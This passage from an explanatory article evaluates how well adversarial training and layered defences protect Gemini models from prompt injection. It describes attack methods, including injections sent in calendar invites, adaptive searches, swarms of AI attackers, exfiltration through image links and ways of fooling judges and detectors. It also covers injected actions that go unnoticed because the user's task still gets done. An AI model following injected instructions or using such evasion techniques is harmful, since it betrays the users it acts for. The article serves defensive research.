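That is a large improvement in the case where training alone had helped least, and it requires only some extra text in the prompt. One possible reason is that Gemini had learned how to respond to an injection but didn't always recognise one in an unfamiliar tool, and the warning made it more likely to detect one. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

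The 6.2% figure comes from one attack in one scenario, so it doesn't establish the new level of risk. The earlier doubts about written warnings also still apply. An attacker can also send a lot of email. If 10,000 people received a trigger and their assistants read it under the test's conditions, a 6.2% success rate would mean 620 stolen secrets.

### Did the training make Gemini worse at other things?

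A model that treated everything as suspicious could resist injections but would be a poor assistant. Google DeepMind says the hardening didn't significantly affect performance on normal tasks. The evidence in its white paper is the model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt.

This shows that the training didn't wreck the model, but not much more. LMArena scores are relative, and a lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. Measuring how the training affected the score would require an otherwise identical model without it. Comparing generations doesn't help, because so much else changed. *Gemini 2.5* reports that 2.5 Flash gained 111 points over 1.5 Flash, but it could have gained that much even if adversarial training had lowered its score by 20 points.

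The score may also be a little too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and that Google was among those that benefited most. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the score, though it doesn't show that Google inflated it.

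A bigger problem is that LMArena mostly tests the wrong thing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, not how well a model does long tasks with real consequences. If this training made Gemini less useful, the problem would most likely appear when Gemini has to act on someone's email. Suppose a user says, "Read Anna's message and do what she asks." The instructions in Anna's message are legitimate, even though they arrive in retrieved data just as an injection would. A model that had learned to ignore all such instructions would fail this request, but its LMArena score might not change.

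## How far can this approach make Gemini robust?

Recent Gemini models resist nearly all existing prompt injections, but a strong enough attacker can still find new ones that work. When Google DeepMind announced the white paper, it said that no model is completely immune and that its aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### The limits that Google DeepMind concedes

Google DeepMind used the same attack algorithms to train and test Gemini 2.5, a limitation that Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The test triggers were new, but Gemini had trained on other triggers from the same algorithms. The improvement in those tests may therefore overstate how well Gemini would resist a different kind of attack.

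Shi and colleagues also concede that they can't quantify Gemini's protection against unknown attacks. An attack success rate describes only a particular set of attacks, and that set can't include attacks nobody has invented yet.

Meta's SecAlign model was trained to resist injections, and its developers reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with prepared attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports 96% on the same kind of task, using an automated search that adapted to the model. The paper compares this with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped, but only against the types of attack used. Google DeepMind attacks each new version of Gemini, which is closer to the second method, but the protection is presumably still limited to known types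 of attack.

The 2025 tests were also narrow. An attack succeeded if Gemini wrote one extra function call, whereas an assistant planning a trip might make dozens of calls and read new outside text after many of them. The tests mostly used text, but an attacker can also put instructions in an image or on a web page that the model sees as a screenshot.

### A low success rate can mean a weak attacker

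Another limit is that, because the attackers' reward signal is weak, a low attack success rate may only mean that the search was poor. This is an inference, but a later experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much a poor search can matter.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked four Gemini models with a group of 16 AI agents. The agents work in eight teams, each starting with a different strategy. Each agent can try 20 triggers on the target, so the group gets up to 320 tries in each scenario. Agents share notes and can see other teams' best triggers. They also get partial credit, for example when the target calls the right function with the wrong details, so they can learn more from a try than whether it succeeded.

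In one of the 100 scenarios, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the injection tries to make the assistant record blood pressure and heart rate readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals like this because they wanted to measure whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all, and a model fooled by an injection might still refuse an action that looks dangerous. Harmless steps can also add up to something harmful. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are all routine tasks.

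This table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded. Attackers had 150 tries in the first four columns and all 320 in the last.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking | 4 Argon, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
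| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A team with only the Flash models as attackers would have recorded three zeros for Argon and might have thought it was immune. Those attackers weren't good enough, and chance doesn't explain the zeros well, since a true success rate above about 3% would probably have produced at least one success in 100 scenarios.

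The 34% could be too low for the same reason. When Argon attacked 3.8 Flash and added each successful strategy to a shared list, it succeeded in 95% of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with 66% when it used a fixed list. Kurakin and colleagues don't report results for the stronger version against Argon itself.

In other ways the experiment is harder on Gemini than real life. The researchers turned off the defences outside the model, and the attacker could keep trying triggers on the same conversation until one worked. Gemini's outputs vary, so a trigger can work by luck, and one success is enough to count. If every trigger had a 1% chance of working, an attacker with 320 tries would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.99³²⁰). So a scenario may count as broken even if the attacker hasn't found a trigger that works reliably. The 2025 tests were stricter on this point because a trigger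 had to work across 500 conversations, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

Shi and colleagues also concede that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack. The table is more encouraging on this point, because Argon is the most capable of these four models and by far the most resistant. Greater capability doesn't have to make a model less secure, although Argon may also have had better security training.

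### Could Gemini share its attackers' blind spots?

In the content system, Gemini models write the attacks, answer them and judge the answers, so all three could plausibly miss the same things. Suppose Gemini doesn't recognise a certain slur in a regional dialect. The attacker may never try to elicit it, the target may use it, and the judge may let it through. The violation rate would then look acceptable even if the target were using the slur.

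The risk is smaller for prompt injections, because the judge there is a fixed rule. But the attacker could still miss some kinds of trigger.

Some evidence supports both parts of this worry. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared an automated search with human attackers on a selection of defences and scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison wasn't equal, because more than 500 people took part in the human competition, but it does show that the search missed some working attacks. The paper also warns that attackers can learn to fool a model judge, which is why its successful attacks were checked by hand.

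However, Argon was the best attacker against itself. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from other companies, each succeeded in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries. An attacker from a different model family might uncover different weaknesses, but in this experiment the attacker's skill mattered more.

### What did outsiders find?

*The Attacker Moves Second* and the swarm experiment both had authors from Google DeepMind. Outside researchers have found plenty of weaknesses too.

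*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Gemini assistants already in public use. The attacker sends a calendar invitation or an email with simple instructions in the subject line, which requires no special hardware, inside access or expertise in machine learning. The researchers shared their findings with Google. In Google DeepMind's own tests, adversarial training had helped least with the calendar.

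*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the model do something harmful and left no sign of this in the model's final answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with an ASR of 8.5%, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an ASR of 0.5%, and participants broke it in 13. The 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 63.8% that Google DeepMind reported for its best attack on 2.5 Pro, because Gray Swan counted every attempt, including the failures that came before a working attack, while Google DeepMind counted only how often the finished trigger worked.

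Participants succeeded most often against 2.5 Pro when it operated a computer through screenshots (16.2% ASR, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools). This supports the worry about testing mostly with text, though the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways. Participants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, which are advantages a real attacker usually lacks.

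Gray Swan then reran 2,679 successful attacks on a larger set of models. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks, at most 369, came from people who had been targeting it. But even if all of those worked again, the success rate of the rest on 2.5 Pro would be about 36%, so Gemini 3 Pro was still much better at resisting these attacks.

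The competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Google DeepMind is now a partner in it. Kurakin and colleagues say that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. That is real progress, but these attacks are static, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that a model can resist static attacks and still be vulnerable to ones that adapt. On 1,024 tasks, the paper's original injections fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.93% of the time. When the attacker could revise each injection and try up to 64 times, the success rate was 92.87%.

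Other tests in 2026 gave very different numbers:

- *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured an ASR of 56.3% for an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 9.5% for the most resistant agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6.
- *LivePI* (2026) measured 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of five models, though two others were within three points.
- *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted every standard AgentDojo attack on the first try. The ASR rose to 5.4% when the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to what the user wanted, and to 10.9% with three tries.

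These figures don't form a trend, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and software around the model. But the last one suggests a weakness that tests would miss if the attacker's goals were unrelated to the user's task. It is probably easier to get an assistant to book a requested meeting at the wrong time than to get it to email a passport number to a stranger.

PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one to produce successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, another Gemini 4 model. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but the claim implies that other benchmarks had produced no successful attacks, which may be another case of weak attacks making a model look immune.

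### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Google replies that a defence can be useful without being perfect. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* argues that the company's approach pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or need more resources.

The published results partly support this. A highly successful trigger against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. Most of the attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tried against Argon had almost no success, so a successful attack may need a model about as good as Argon and many attempts. *SecPO* (2026) found a similar effect in a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, where adversarial training cut the attack success rate about tenfold and increased the effort needed for the attacks that still worked.

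Raising the cost of an attack protects people less if the attacker can reuse a trigger, because the cost is then spread over many victims. If the attacker has to find a new trigger for each person, mass attacks are no longer worthwhile, but attacking someone who can approve large payments could still be. The cost will also probably fall over time, as attackers also get better models.

The attacks that remain may also be harder for the victim to notice. In one set of tests in *SecPO*, 75 of the 140 successful attacks also let the model finish the user's task. A user who gets the result they asked for has little reason to check what else the model did.

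### The layers around Gemini in Workspace

Since the model will sometimes be fooled, Google puts other protections around it in Workspace, its suite of office apps. Google lists five:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in content such as emails and files.
- "Security thought reinforcement" adds reminders to the prompt, telling Gemini to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content.
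- Sanitising removes suspicious links and stops Gemini's answer from loading outside images. Without this, an attacker could try to hide private data in an image's web address, and the user's browser would send it out when it loaded the image.
- A confirmation step asks the user to approve certain risky actions.
- Notifications tell the user when Google has dealt with a security problem.

The reminders resemble the Warning defence, which worked well alongside adversarial training in the white paper. The classifiers are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested Model Armor, a Google detector, in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an adaptive attack with access to the detector's scores succeeded more than 90% of the time.

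Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are independent. If the model falls for 10% of attacks and a classifier independently misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. But an adaptive attacker will look for text that fools both at once. *The Attacker Moves Second* found such text even against several detectors combined.

Confirmation and link sanitising are more useful because they can work even after Gemini has been fooled. In the passport example, the user would see a request to email a stranger and could say no. But they might not read it carefully, especially if they approve twenty such requests a day.

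There is a little evidence on how Gemini performs with outside defences switched on. Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, which has its own protections. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. With the defences off, it had succeeded in about 89% of the researchers' own scenarios, but there it had 150 tries and harmless goals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the defences.

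Google also keeps updating these layers, using the synthetic variants of new attacks that Gavish describes. This should reduce how long a new attack works, but someone has to discover the attack first.

### Designing the system so that a fooled model does less harm

Debenedetti and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of protection in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, assumes that an attacker can always fool the model. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every function call against security rules. If the user asks for a summary, the stranger's email can't add a step that sends the passport number, because the first model wrote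 the program without seeing that email. If the program does send an email, a rule can still stop private data from going to an address the user never supplied.

CaMeL can't stop injected text from affecting the second model's output, so an injection could still produce a false summary. This is a serious gap because, in *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 96.86% of the time when they only had to change its answer, and 83.51% when they had to change something in an application. CaMeL would also work poorly on a request like "Read Anna's message and do what she asks", because nobody can write the program without reading the message.

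*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some features of the restricted Python used in CaMeL's programs make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. The paper recommends a language designed for security, and presents CaMeL as an addition to other defences.

### What has Google disclosed since Gemini 2.5?

Google has published less about how later models perform under its own automated attacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach, and that card gives no attack success rates. The safety results listed in the 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash cards come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming.

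Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than those cards, and Kurakin and colleagues cite it for the result of less than 1% on attacks from the Gray Swan competition. Their own paper adds results for adaptive attacks, which that static figure doesn't cover. But the paper doesn't compare any Gemini model with a version that had no adversarial training, so it can't show how much of Argon's resistance came from that training.
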